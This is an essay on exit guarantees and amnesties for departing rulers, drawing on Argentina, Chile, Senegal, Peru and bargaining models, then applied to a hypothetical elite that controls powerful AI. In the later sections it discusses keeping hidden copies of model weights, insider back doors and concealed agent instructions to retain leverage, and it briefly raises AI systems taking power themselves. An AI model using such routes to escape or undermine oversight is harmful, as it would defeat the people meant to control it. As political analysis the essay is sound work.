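# Technologies that could make exit guarantees for AI-controlling elites self-enforcing

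## Exit guarantees and why past ones were broken

An exit guarantee is a promise of immunity, property, income or a reserved role that people in power receive in return for giving up power. Generals have asked for such promises before handing government to civilians, and presidents have asked for them before elections they expected to lose. The most common guarantee is an amnesty, a law that stops courts from punishing certain past crimes, but leaders have also been promised pensions, senate seats and that their bank accounts would not be seized.

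In every exit guarantee, the departing rulers promise to hand over power and not try to retake it, and the successor government, meaning whoever governs afterwards, promises not to punish them or take their property. Most of the trouble with these guarantees arises because the handover happens on a set date, while the successor must keep its promise for as long as the former rulers live, through elections and changes of party.

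The same problem could arise with artificial intelligence. Control over the most capable AI systems might end up with an AI-controlling elite, the few people in companies or government who decide what those systems and the computers running them do. Ending that situation peacefully might require an exit guarantee, which the elite would have good reason to doubt. Several technologies and institutions might make the guarantee self-enforcing, meaning that each side would prefer to keep it at every later moment, even without goodwill. A third party could hold assets that a side forfeits if it cheats. Chips could report how their owners use them. AI agents could refuse orders that breach the settlement, and foreign states or courts could back it. Whether these measures would work depends a good deal on how the older guarantees failed.

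### Time inconsistency

Suppose a president agrees on 1 March to leave office on 1 June, and the opposition leader promises in return not to prosecute. In rough numbers, the opposition leader values taking office at 10 and gets 0 if the president stays. Prosecuting the old ruler would be popular, so it adds 2 for the opposition leader. The president values staying in office at 5, a safe retirement at 7 and prison at 0.

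In March, the promise is worth making because it would bring the opposition leader 10 instead of 0. But by 2 June the president would be gone, and the new leader would already have the 10 and could get 12 by breaking the promise. The president can foresee this in March, expects to end up with 0 after leaving, and so stays. The opposition leader then gets 0 and the president gets 5, instead of the 10 and 7 they would have had if the promise had held.

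Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise that is worth making today is no longer worth keeping once the other side has done its part. The opposition leader may have meant the promise sincerely in March, but that doesn't help, because the leader faces different choices in June and may be replaced after the next election. The deal would hold if prosecuting imposed a loss of more than 2 on the new government.

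For most departing rulers, a guarantee rests on the return threat, their chance of retaking power by force or by control of key systems. Barbara Geddes, a political scientist who compared how authoritarian regimes end, observed that departing regimes lose most of their bargaining power when they leave office. Loyal officers retire, and the new government picks their replacements and takes over the ministries and their files. Some outgoing regimes slow the decline by keeping command of the army or writing vetoes into the constitution, and some rulers distrust these protections and go abroad. But their power usually still declines, and a guarantee that rests on the return threat weakens with it.

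### How three guarantees wore away

Argentina's armed forces ruled from 1976 to 1983, and a state commission later documented nearly 9,000 forced disappearances under the regime. In September 1983, weeks before the election that ended their rule, the generals decreed an amnesty for themselves. The new Congress annulled it that December, and two years later a civilian court convicted five former junta commanders.

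Argentina's army won a longer-lasting guarantee after its exit from power because it could still frighten the government. The Full Stop Law of December 1986 gave courts sixty days to summon suspects and ended the criminal liability of anyone not summoned by then. Judges hurried and summoned several hundred officers before the deadline. In April 1987 officers mutinied. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which required courts to presume that most officers below the top ranks had acted under orders and so were not criminally liable.

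Congress repealed both laws in 1998, but this had very little effect. The repeal applied only from the day it passed, and Argentine criminal law gives an accused person the benefit of the mildest law in force at any point since the act, so officers whom the laws had covered stayed covered. Congress broke the guarantee in August 2003 by annulling both laws, as though they had never had any effect. The Supreme Court upheld the annulment on 14 June 2005 in the case of Julio Simón, a former police officer. The Due Obedience Law did not cover the theft of children, so prosecutors could charge Simón over a couple's baby daughter while the law shielded him from charges over the kidnapping and torture of her parents. A federal judge had refused to accept this difference in treatment in 2001. Argentine courts have since convicted more than a thousand people for the crimes of the dictatorship.

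The timing fits the view that the return threat had faded. The last army mutiny failed in December 1990, and by 2003 Congress had little to fear from the army. But the law had changed too. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held, in a case about a massacre in Peru, that amnesties for grave human rights violations have no legal effect, and the Argentine Supreme Court relied on that ruling. An army as strong as that of 1987 might still have deterred the judges, but this was never tested.

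Chile's legislature left the country's amnesty law unchanged, but judges later reinterpreted it. Augusto Pinochet's military government issued the law, Decree Law 2191, in April 1978 to grant amnesty for crimes committed between the coup of 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978. Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 and gave up the presidency in March 1990. The new government lacked the votes to repeal the decree, partly because Pinochet's constitution had given seats to appointed senators. In August 1990 the Supreme Court upheld the decree, and judges continued to close cases under it.

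Chile's amnesty covered only crimes that were over by 10 March 1978, which left a gap for cases of disappeared prisoners. If a prisoner vanished in 1974 and nobody ever found a body, a court had no proof of death, and in law a kidnapping continues until the victim is found. The crime had therefore outlasted the amnesty period. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1999, and in November 2004 it upheld the conviction of Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, over a man who had disappeared in 1975. Oddly, this meant that an officer who had hidden a body lost the amnesty, while one who had left a body in the street kept it. In September 2006 the Inter-American Court ruled against the amnesty decree, and that December the Supreme Court removed the disparity by treating such killings as crimes under international law that no amnesty could cover.

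The wording of the decree was the same in 2006 as in 1990. Pinochet stayed on as commander of the army until March 1998, and the Supreme Court began to depart from its old reading of the decree that year. But a 1997 reform had also brought new judges onto the court, and British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998, so it's hard to say how much of the shift was due to a weaker army.

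Senegal's guarantee began to fail much sooner, after about thirty months. Between 2021 and 2024, President Macky Sall's security forces put down opposition protests. Amnesty International counted at least 65 deaths, mostly from bullets, according to The Star's *Senegal top court rejects bid to lift amnesty for protest deaths* (2025). Sall's government denied any wrongdoing. In March 2024, weeks before Sall left office, parliament passed an amnesty covering the whole period. The amnesty also freed the opposition politicians Bassirou Diomaye Faye and Ousmane Sonko less than two weeks before a presidential election, which Newsday reported that Faye won easily.

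If one reads that law as a bargain, Faye and Sonko received their share immediately. They were freed and used that freedom to campaign, which no later vote could undo. The people who had shot at or beaten protesters received protection that the new government would have to keep granting.

In April 2025 the new majority, led by Sonko's party Pastef, voted 126 to 20 to narrow the amnesty. The revision removed murder, torture and forced disappearance from the amnesty, except where the act was linked to exercising a public freedom or a democratic right. That exception would presumably have protected protesters more often than police. Aissata Tall Sall, who leads an opposition coalition, called the revision a "law of settling scores", while a Pastef deputy said it sought justice, not revenge. Pastef said the revision merely interpreted the 2024 law, according to *Senegal's Constitutional Council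 Invalidates Law Narrowing Amnesty Scope, Citing Rights Violations* (2025).

Twenty-four deputies challenged the law interpreting the amnesty, invoking the rule against applying harsher criminal laws to past acts. On 23 April the Constitutional Council struck down the law's central article. SenePlus' *LA LOI INTERPRÉTATIVE DE L'AMNISTIE CENSURÉE* (2025) reported that the article allowed prosecutors to pursue acts that parliament had already amnestied, and that it was harsher than the law it amended.

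So the guarantee had held, on its face. But the Council also objected that the revision still left murder and torture inside the amnesty whenever they were linked to a public freedom, although Senegal's international commitments allow no time limit on prosecuting such crimes. An opinion piece, SenePlus' *LA VÉRITÉ FACE À LA MANŒUVRE*, reproduces the passage. The same defect would seem to affect the original amnesty. BSS's *Senegal constitutional council overrules revised amnesty law* reports that both camps claimed to have won, and quotes a constitutional lawyer who thought the decision could be read in favour of either. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Senegal 2025* takes the decision to mean that the amnesty does not prevent prosecutions for killings and torture.

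Prosecutors proceeded on that basis. allAfrica's *Sénégal: Événements politico-judiciaires entre 2021 et 2024* (2026) reports that the Dakar prosecutor's office received two official letters about the violence in late July 2025 and opened an investigation. On 22 September 2026 a Dakar court brought the first charges, including crimes against humanity, a classification that allows prosecution despite the amnesty, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal: Violences politiques de 2021-2024* (2026). That report lists three people charged, while AFP (2026), in *Senegal lays first charges over political unrest despite amnesty law*, counted four that week. By 2 October five people had been charged, more prosecutions were to follow, and the provisional death toll was 76, according to Ndongo (2026), in *Événements 2021-2024*.

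The three people in the September report are minor figures: a campus security guard, and a former youth minister's protocol officer and bodyguard. Amnesty International's director in Senegal complained that no one had yet acted against the head of the gendarmerie. The amnesty law is still on the books, and a Senegalese human rights league was calling for its repeal in October, according to Ndongo's *Enquêtes sur les événements de 2021 à 2024*. The new majority failed to narrow the amnesty by statute, but the Council's reasoning and the prosecutor's choice of charge then gave it much of what it wanted.

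### Peru's amnesty in December 2026

A similar contest continues in Peru. In 1995, President Alberto Fujimori's government passed amnesties for soldiers and police who had fought the Shining Path insurgency. The Inter-American Court declared them void in 2001, in the ruling that helped undo Argentina's laws. Peru enacted another amnesty in August 2025. Law 32419 covers soldiers, police and members of village self-defence committees for acts between 1980 and 2000, and the national ombudsman's office challenged it a month later, as Saavedra (2026) reported in *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia*.

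The last two of the seven magistrates on Peru's Constitutional Tribunal cast their votes on the amnesty law on 2 December 2026. *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law* (Martinez, 2026) reports that striking the law down takes five votes. Three magistrates are therefore enough to save it. The tribunal had not published an outcome by 3 December, when *Ley de Amnistía* (Chávez Cardoza, 2026) reported that the magistrates still had to submit their written reasons. The tribunal had promised a ruling before the end of the year.

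Law 32419 came a quarter of a century after the last of the acts it covers, and nobody left power in exchange for it. It is more an attempt to restore an exit guarantee than a guarantee itself. It shows that a later majority sympathetic to the old security forces can restore protection that an earlier court took away. This is little comfort to the people relying on that protection, because their safety then depends on who won the last election and on the views of seven magistrates.

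### Implementation and lasting protection

Such promises don't always fail, despite the cases of Argentina, Chile and Senegal. Mallinder (2018), in *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements*, assembled data on 289 amnesties connected with armed conflict and peace processes up to 2016, and found that governments implemented 83 per cent of the amnesty commitments in peace agreements. More than 49 per cent of the comprehensive peace agreements signed since 1990 provided for amnesty, while 15 per cent provided for holding people to account in court.

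That high rate is a reason not to be too cynical about amnesties, but implementing an amnesty ordinarily means passing the law and applying it to the people it names. Argentina did that in 1987, Chilean judges applied the 1978 decree for years, and Senegal's amnesty freed prisoners within days. By that standard, all three promises were kept. A departing ruler needs to know whether the protection will still be there in twenty years, which an implementation rate can't show. The useful measure would be a survival rate, meaning the share of amnesties in force in a given year that still protected their beneficiaries ten or twenty years later.

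Members of non-state armed groups are the most common beneficiaries in Mallinder's data. State actors (soldiers, police, officials) benefited from 72 of the 289 amnesties, and only 14 applied to them alone. An exit guarantee for people who control a state, or something as powerful as one, is more like those 72 than the rest. Rebels who accept an amnesty also pose a different problem for the successor, which often wants to prevent further fighting and knows that breaking the promise could restart it.

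Amnesties that cover state actors are more often unconditional than those for armed groups. The most common conditions in the data are that combatants disarm, renounce violence and do not reoffend. Conditions that would benefit victims, such as telling the truth about past acts or paying towards reparations, are rarer, and Mallinder suggests that beneficiaries resist them because meeting them damages reputations. An unconditional amnesty may be more fragile, even though it looks like a better deal for the person leaving, because victims got nothing from it and have good reason to keep contesting it. This is conjecture, since the data cover how governments designed their amnesties but not how long they lasted.

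Mallinder's figures fit Peru rather well. State actors are included in 43 per cent of the amnesties that governments granted after a peace agreement, a higher share than during the fighting. The most common legal effect of amnesties in that period is to stop trials already under way. Soldiers and officials seem to seek protection when prosecution becomes likely, which is often after they have lost the power to demand it.

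### What an AI-controlling elite would hand over, and what it would fear

No one has negotiated an exit from control over AI, so this case is hypothetical. Suppose a handful of executives and controlling shareholders, a few officials in charge of a state programme, or some mix of the two decide what the most capable AI systems do. Suppose also that those systems do much of the work of the economy, the police and the army. The group then comes under pressure, perhaps from foreign states, its own staff or its members' fear of one another, to hand control to an elected government.

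What they would give up is less tangible than a palace and an army:

| What the elite holds | What handing it over involves | What could stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that training produces and that make up an AI model | Giving the successor the files and deleting all other copies | A hidden copy, since copying a file leaves the original in place |
| Compute: the specialised chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run | Transferring ownership, contracts and physical access | Undeclared chips, or rented capacity abroad |
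| Credentials: passwords, signing keys and administrator rights | Cancelling the old keys and issuing new ones | A back door that an insider planted earlier |
| Agents: AI systems already at work, with standing instructions and access to accounts | Stopping them or giving them new instructions | Instructions concealed in a running task or in the model's training |

The right-hand column concerns the elite's own promise not to come back. A general who surrenders tanks no longer has them, and everyone can see where they are. But an elite that hands over model weights could keep a perfect copy, and the successor might never find out whether it had. A stolen or retained copy is of little use without a lot of compute to run it on, so the chips may matter more to a settlement than the weights.

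Geddes's observation could carry over in either of two ways. Issuing new credentials might disarm the old elite within hours, far faster than an army changes its loyalties, and leave its members with less bargaining power than a retired colonel. Or a hidden copy and a secret data centre might let them threaten to return for years. Both sides would have to plan without knowing which was true, and each would have reason to suspect the worst. Geddes also found that military regimes negotiate their exits more readily than personalist rulers do. One explanation is that officers still have an army to go back to. The head of an AI company has nothing comparable after signing the company away.

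Some of the elite's fears would be familiar. If its members had taken power unlawfully or used AI systems against the public, they would fear prison. Otherwise they might worry more about losing their property, since a successor could nationalise their companies, tax away their shares or hold them personally liable for harm their systems had caused. If AI did most of the work, ownership might be the only large source of income left, so losing it would be harder to recover from than it is now.

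They would also fear that a successor could more easily break its word, using the AI systems they had handed over to hunt them down. Argentina's officers did not have this fear, or not to the same degree. Governments have often hesitated to prosecute former rulers because soldiers might refuse orders and officials might stall. In the numerical example, such refusals and delays are part of the cost that has to exceed 2. Automated surveillance and administration, and police work that no longer needs the consent of many officers, could remove much of that cost.

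Citizens would also have less to bargain with. Rulers have historically needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes out of their wages and serve in armies. A general strike hurts a ruler by stopping production, and a ruler who orders conscripts to fire on a crowd is in serious trouble if they refuse. If AI systems do the work and robots or automated weapons do the guarding, the elite would lose very little if people refused to work or serve. Citizens would still have votes, moral authority, the ability to protest in large numbers and whatever help other states were willing to give. But they would have less to offer or threaten, and the elite would have less reason to leave. This suggests striking such a bargain early, while human labour still matters and both sides still need something from each other. That is an inference from how bargaining works, and nobody has tested it.

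Almost nobody has written about exit guarantees for people who control AI. The nearest research concerns transitions from dictatorship and agreements about AI between states. Results from either field need an argument before they apply to AI-controlling elites, as the history of amnesties shows. The Supreme Courts of Argentina and Chile and the Constitutional Council in Senegal all relied on the principle that some crimes are too grave for a domestic law to forgive. That principle would mostly not apply to an AI-controlling elite that had killed and tortured no one, so its immunity might hold up better than Pinochet's decree. But a legislature that wants to tax or nationalise the elite's company needs only a majority and perhaps some compensation, and the history of amnesties is little guide to how long a promise not to do so would last.

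## When a guarantee enforces itself

Argentina's and Chile's officers were safest while they still had an army behind them, but the ability to return to power may not be enough to persuade an elite to leave. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an army that rules a country and the opposition that would succeed it. In the model, the threat to return is never enough by itself to make leaving worthwhile. The army leaves only if it also keeps some income that the successor can't take without a fight.

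### Why the return threat is too weak by itself

The model runs in periods, which one can think of as years. Control of the state yields income and policy benefits each year, and Fearon and Francois set their combined value to 1. Six quantities determine what happens. The values in the right-hand column are illustrative and don't describe any real country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
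| δ | What a benefit that arrives next year is worth today, as a fraction of its full value | 0.9 |
| S | The chance that an elite in power gets through a year without a successful uprising | 0.95 |
| β | The yearly income that remains after a violent uprising | 0.8 |
| p | The fraction of its strength that the elite keeps after leaving, so that an attempt to retake power succeeds with chance p × S | 0.95 |
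| ρ | The chance that the return threat lasts another year | 0.97 |
| α | The share of yearly income that the elite keeps under its direct control after leaving | 0.86 (derived below) |

Let V be the total value to the elite of staying in power. With chance S it survives the year, collects the whole income of 1, and faces the same prospects a year later. Otherwise it loses everything. So V = S(1 + δV), which rearranges to

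V = S/(1 − δS) = 0.95/0.145 ≈ 6.55.

Collecting the income for ever at no risk would be worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, a value Fearon and Francois call Π. The opposition gets nothing while the elite rules, but each year it has a 5 per cent chance of a successful uprising, which would give it 0.8 a year from then on. This makes its position worth about 2.76. The two sides' positions are worth 9.31 together, which is 0.69 less than Π because of the expected damage from an uprising. An agreed exit could avoid that loss and leave both sides better off.

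Suppose the elite hands over everything. The successor decides each year how much to pay the former rulers, who can accept the payment or try to retake power. An attempt succeeds with chance pS and returns them to their former position, so it is worth pS(1 + δV), which equals pV, or 6.22 in the example. Knowing this, the successor pays just enough to deter an attempt, about 0.79 a year. The payments stop once the former rulers can no longer threaten to return.

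Leaving is therefore worth 6.22 to the elite and staying 6.55, so it stays. Since p is below 1, pV is below V whatever the other numbers are, so the elite would refuse even if leaving reduced its strength by only a thousandth and it never lost any more. Unlike the president in the earlier example, who expected prison, this elite would be rich and free after leaving, but it still refuses because the successor would keep all the savings from a peaceful exit.

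Fearon and Francois argue that former rulers cannot credibly deter this by threatening a coup over any breach, because governments can break promises by degrees. A successor might trim a pension this year and replace a friendly commander the next, and no single step would be worth a coup. They are replying to a 1995 model by Daniel Sutter, in which the threat is believable because a new government is assumed either to keep its whole promise or to break all of it.

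### Keeping a share

In the second version of the model, the elite keeps direct control of a share α of the income by staffing the offices, running the mines or owning the firms that produce it. The successor can pass a law claiming this share, but the law alone wouldn't transfer any money. To get the money, the successor would have to abandon the arrangement and provoke the elite into trying to retake power.

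That would be a gamble. With chance 1 − pS, or 0.0975, the old elite fails and the successor has everything, worth 10. With chance pS, or 0.9025, the old elite returns and the successor is left hoping for an uprising, which is worth 2.76 from next year and so 2.48 today. On average, the gamble is worth

0.9025 × 2.48 + 0.0975 × 10 ≈ 3.22.

The successor will accept any arrangement that leaves it with at least 3.22. The elite proposes the terms, so it can claim the remaining 6.78. A share α that lasts until the return threat disappears is worth α/(1 − ρδ) in total, so 6.78 corresponds to a share of about 0.86.

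| Outcome | Value to the elite | Value to the successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elite stays | 6.55 | 2.76 | 9.31 |
| The elite hands over everything | 6.22 | 3.78 | 10 |
| The elite leaves but keeps 0.86 of the income | 6.78 | 3.22 | 10 |

The elite now prefers to leave. Its chance of winning a fight is the same in the second and third rows, but in the third row the successor has to start the fight.

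If the elite kept a share of 0.86, the successor would win an election, form a government and control only about a seventh of what the state can distribute. There is little room to bargain, since the elite would rather stay than accept less than about 0.83. The successor agrees mostly because each year there is a 3 per cent chance that the return threat disappears and it takes everything. That prospect makes up about two thirds of its total of 3.22, though the wait would average 33 years. Fearon and Francois call the result power-sharing and "at best partial democratization". A guarantee that never eroded could give the elite the same total of 6.78 with a yearly share of only 0.68, but later majorities would have to give up that share for ever.

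Such a deal is possible only if p and ρ are both high enough. The thresholds are

p* = 1/[(1 − δS)(Π − δV<sub>O</sub>)] ≈ 0.917

ρ* = [S − (1 − δS)]/(δS) ≈ 0.942

where V<sub>O</sub> is the 2.76 that the opposition can expect if the elite stays. Below p*, the successor's odds in a fight are so good that it won't tolerate a share large enough to tempt the elite out. At p = 0.90, for example, the largest share it would tolerate is worth 6.43 to the elite, which is less than 6.55. Below ρ*, the elite would lose its income too soon, and even a share of 100 per cent wouldn't make up for that.

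Exit becomes easier if uprisings are more destructive. If an uprising would halve yearly income instead of cutting it by a fifth, p* falls to about 0.82. Staying is worth the same to the elite, because it loses everything in a successful uprising either way. But the successor can expect less if the old rulers return, so it is more careful to keep the deal.

### Myanmar's constitution and the 2021 coup

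Fearon and Francois illustrate the model with Myanmar, whose generals wrote a constitution in 2008 before letting civilians share power. The constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block amendments, and barred the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency. Her party won the 2015 election, then created a post above the president for her. The generals signaled that a coup was possible, then gave way. The party found it much harder to reach the army's income, which came from jade mines in conflict areas and from conglomerates run by the generals' families and friends. The army also kept control of the ministry that ran local administration.

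In November 2020 the party won again by a landslide, even in places where many voters were soldiers, and on 1 February 2021 the army seized power. In a further version of Fearon and Francois's model, an elite can learn that it is about to lose its threat to return to power. It then always carries out the threat first, because it will have no leverage afterwards. This fits the timing of the coup, though the army chief Min Aung Hlaing's wish to be head of state may also have played a part. Since Fearon and Francois designed the model to make sense of Myanmar, the fit is only weak evidence for it.

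Foreign aid and investment had given the generals another reason to open up. If an exit raises the country's yearly income by a tenth, p* in the example falls from 0.917 to about 0.83. The extra income makes no difference when the elite hands over everything, since the successor would keep all of it. The incentive also works only if foreigners withdraw the money when the old rulers return, and that threat may be weakening. *Myanmar's Dictator Wants to Rebuild Ties With the West* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Min Aung Hlaing is now president and civil war continues. *World warms to Myanmar chief despite deadly strikes on hospitals* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported that by December governments that had once shunned him were accepting him again.

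### Are dictators safer under their own constitutions?

Myanmar's constitution did little to restrain the successor, but in a larger sample, dictators fared better when the new democracy kept a constitution from the dictatorship. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and recorded whether the last dictator was in exile, was in prison or had been killed within a year of leaving office. One of these happened in 5 of the 54 cases where such a constitution was kept (9 per cent) and in 14 of the other 59 (24 per cent).

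The gap of 15 percentage points grows to 19 when Albertus and Menaldo control for national income, growth, population, civil war and the dictator's record in international conflicts. But a strong dictator might be able both to impose a constitution and to stay out of prison, without the constitution protecting him. To deal with this, they chose two factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but shouldn't otherwise affect a dictator's fate: the age of the country's state institutions and whether the dictatorship's legislature had real power. Using only the variation in constitutions that these two factors predict, they again found less punishment under inherited constitutions.

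This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. For dictators who had ruled for more than a year, the estimated reduction in the probability of punishment exceeds 100 percentage points, which is impossible. An old and capable state might also protect its former rulers in other ways, such as through a police force that dislikes disorder. Albertus and Menaldo answer that strength alone doesn't explain who escaped punishment. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was powerful but left no constitution and went into exile, while the much weaker B. J. Habibie of Indonesia left one and was safe.

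The measure also covers only one year, so Augusto Pinochet counts as unpunished even though British police arrested him eight years after he gave up the presidency. In a second test that partly makes up for this, Albertus and Menaldo found that former dictators lived longer after leaving office if their constitutions survived. Albertus (2019), in *The Fate of Former Authoritarian Elites Under Democracy*, later extended the research from dictators to the senior figures around them, using Latin American cases from 1900 to 2015. But survival and return to office are still rough guides to whether a particular promise held.

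Why would a new democracy obey a constitution that its former dictator wrote? Albertus and Menaldo offer four reasons:

- Replacing it takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble.
- A written text helps the army and other members of the old elite agree on what counts as a breach, so that they can resist together.
- A government that ignores the laws it dislikes gives others an excuse to ignore its own.
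- The old elite can use its early advantages to gain new ones, such as favourable electoral districts.

Fearon and Francois object that none of this stops a popular government from declaring the constitution illegitimate and offering the old elite slightly more than they would gain from a coup. They argue that dictators who keep an army and a source of income are safe because of them, and that the constitution mostly reflects this. Some data fit this view. Albertus and Menaldo found that armies were about a third larger in democracies that inherited a constitution. But these democracies were also 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which gives small parties seats and makes large majorities rarer. Senegal's former rulers had no such protection when the new majority voted to narrow their amnesty.

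The objection also depends partly on Fearon and Francois's model, which treats the elite as a single player who always knows when to fight. A real elite is hundreds of officers or shareholders, each of whom would rather not resist alone, and a clear written rule could help them act together. Albertus and Menaldo (2020) still hold in *The Stickiness of 'Bad' Institutions* that many authoritarian constitutions bind the democracies that follow, and call these constitutions "remarkably sticky".

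Both accounts could be right, but about different promises. A new government gives up very little by leaving one retired general alone, so a constitution and some fear of trouble may be enough to protect him. The same constitution may not be enough to protect a promise that leaves former rulers most of the country's income, because keeping that promise costs the government a great deal. An AI-controlling elite would want something closer to the second promise.

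### Secret files as insurance

In 1989 communist parties in several countries offered free elections in return for promises of amnesty. They soon lost power and had no court or army to enforce the promises, yet many of the new governments kept them. *Captured Commitments* (Nalepa, 2010), which studies Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, argues that this was because the secret police had recruited informers inside opposition movements, and the opposition didn't know who they were. A new government that opened the files might find its own leaders in them.

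Suppose exposing former collaborators would win a new governing party support worth 2, but the party sees a 30 per cent chance that it would lose leaders worth 10. The expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain, so the party leaves the files closed. The communists' offer might itself be a warning of infiltration, since a regime with few informers among its opponents would have less reason to trust them. Nalepa's book on the same subject, *Skeletons in the closet*, supports the argument with interviews, archives and survey experiments.

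This protection doesn't depend on the old rulers' ability to fight, but it has limits. In Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria, parties descended from the communists passed laws restricting former collaborators' access to public office while they held parliamentary majorities. *A Model of Strategic Preemption* (Kaminski and Nalepa 2014) treats this as a way of forestalling something worse. If so, these parties no longer trusted the files to protect them. *A Model of Transparency Regimes* describes how a politician with nothing to hide may also keep the files closed, because an opponent under suspicion is easier to beat, so closed files don't always mean that a government fears what is in them.

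### The model applied to AI

Fearon and Francois wrote about armies, and their results apply to an AI-controlling elite only to the extent that the quantities in their model do. S may be the most important of these quantities. If AI systems do most of the work and the guarding, an uprising has little chance of success and S is close to 1. At S = 0.99, staying is worth 9.08 out of a possible 10, and both thresholds rise to between 0.98 and 0.99. At S = 1, staying wastes nothing, so leaving would produce no saving to share and the elite has no reason to leave.

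Exit would then require some new gain, such as foreign trade that begins only after the handover. If exit raised yearly income by a tenth, even an elite with S = 1 might leave, provided p was at least 0.91 and ρ at least 0.99.

The elite might also fear someone other than the public. A rival faction, a foreign state or the AI systems themselves could take power from it, and S would then be lower than the public's weakness suggests. If the whole 5 per cent yearly risk in the example came from a rival who would give the opposition nothing, the opposition could expect nothing while the elite stayed. The successor would then have much more to lose from a fight that put the elite back in power, and p* would fall from 0.917 to about 0.69. This assumes that the handover ends the danger from the rival, which it might not. But it suggests that an elite whose members fear one another could be easier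 to bargain with than one that fears only the public.

Handing over the AI systems would also lower p, perhaps within hours, once the successor had issued new credentials. If p fell to 0.5, the largest share the successor would tolerate would be worth 3.57 to the elite, little more than half the value of staying. The elite therefore has the most reason to refuse the clean handover that the public would want.

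A hidden copy of the weights or a back door could keep p high, but it wouldn't deter a successor that didn't know about it. Fearon and Francois assume that both sides know p. A successor that wrongly believed p was only 0.3 might seize the elite's income and start a fight that it would have avoided had it known the true value. The elite could announce that it had a back door, but an elite without one would have reason to claim the same. Demonstrating the back door might prove that it exists, but would also show the successor what to close.

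Searching for hidden copies is itself dangerous. If the elite learns that an upcoming inspection will find its back door, it has a reason to use the back door before the inspection. This is much the same position Myanmar's generals were in after the 2020 election. The elite would therefore probably need some other protection before the inspectors arrived.

The retained share would be easier to seize from an AI-controlling elite than it was in Myanmar, where the jade mines were in conflict areas and the new government would have had to risk violence to take them. The successor government governs the land a data centre stands on and can usually cut off its power. Company shares are even easier to take, since a court can order a change in the register. To make seizure as risky as it was in Myanmar, the elite would have to defend its data centres by force or keep running AI systems that the government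 couldn't do without. Either way, it would keep the control over powerful AI that the exit was meant to end.

Records of what politicians had asked AI systems over the years might work better. They could be as embarrassing as a police archive, and the elite could keep a copy after handing over the original. But threatening to publish them may be a crime, and the threat would weaken as those politicians retired. Convincing forgeries would also make genuine records easier to deny.

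### A test for any guarantee

An exit guarantee for an AI-controlling elite would ideally let its members keep some income without the means to retake power. Something other than their own force would then have to make a breach costly. The successor's choice in the model can be rewritten as a test that covers this case too. Let G be what the successor gains by breaking the promise, q the chance that a breach leads to a forfeiture, and F the value of what the successor would then forfeit. The promise holds while

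G ≤ q × F.

In the worked example, G is the value of the elite's share, 6.78. The chance of forfeiture is the chance that the old elite succeeds in returning, 0.9025. The successor would then lose everything except its hope of a later uprising, worth 2.48, so F is 10 − 2.48, or 7.52. Multiplying 0.9025 by 7.52 gives 6.78, so the elite has asked for the largest share that passes the test.

In the earlier example of the president and the opposition leader, prosecution was worth 2. A forfeiture that followed only one time in four would have to be worth 8 to deter it. A small but certain penalty may therefore protect a former ruler better than a severe one that probably won't be imposed.

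Under the test, the forfeiture can come from sources other than an army. In Nalepa's account, a government that opens the files risks its own leaders' careers. A constitution can raise q if it helps people agree that a breach has occurred and act on it. A bond, an asset that a party loses if it breaks its promise, supplies F directly. The test also applies to the elite's half of the bargain, where G is the value of retaking power through a hidden copy and F is whatever the elite would lose if the attempt failed or was discovered.

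The test assumes that governments weigh costs and gains, but some will break a promise at a loss because they think it wrong to keep it. The guarantee also has to pass the test in every later year, not only when the two sides sign. In Argentina the threat of return faded, so q fell while many voters still wanted trials. With AI, G could change faster than q. If the elite's protected income grew tenfold in the decade after the exit, the gain from seizing it would also grow about tenfold, and a penalty that had deterred the first successor might be too small to deter the third.

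## Assets held in escrow

An escrow could keep a breach expensive even if a former elite's own strength fades. A third party holds assets, which are released or forfeited under conditions that the two sides agreed in advance. For example, a successor government might deposit 100 with a foreign bank and agree to forfeit it if it prosecutes the former rulers. F is then 100 in the test G ≤ q × F, and it doesn't shrink as officers loyal to the former rulers retire.

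### From hostages to bonds

Rulers once gave each other their children as security for a treaty. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why it can help to give someone else a hold over you. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A firm that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow, because its lenders have no way to make it pay. A new government similarly struggles to make the people it wants to retire trust its promises, since they would have to sue it in its own courts.

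Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the prisoner has committed a serious crime, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who can then use it against him if he goes to the police.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, works out how large the hostage must be. One player decides whether to trust another, who gets R for honouring the trust and a larger amount, T, for abusing it. Before the game starts, the second player can post a hostage worth K, which they lose only if they abuse the trust. Honouring the trust is then better for the second player if K is greater than T − R. For the opposition leader in the earlier example, T − R is 2.

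Raub points out an odd implication of this simple model. Someone who intends to behave well should be willing to post a hostage of any size, and people plainly aren't. One likely reason is that a judge can make mistakes. If there is a chance w that the successor loses its bond without having broken the promise, the test becomes

G ≤ (q − w) × F.

If the bond (F) is 100, the chance of forfeiting it after a breach (q) is 0.8, and the chance of forfeiting it wrongly (w) is 0.1, the bond deters a breach that would gain up to 70. It would deter a gain of up to 80 if w were zero. An honest successor can expect to lose 10.

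A hostage is also useless if the giver can bear to lose it or the holder can't bear to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son as security for an agreement. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen let the boy live. A custodian might likewise hesitate to seize a bond if a poor country needed the money for food.

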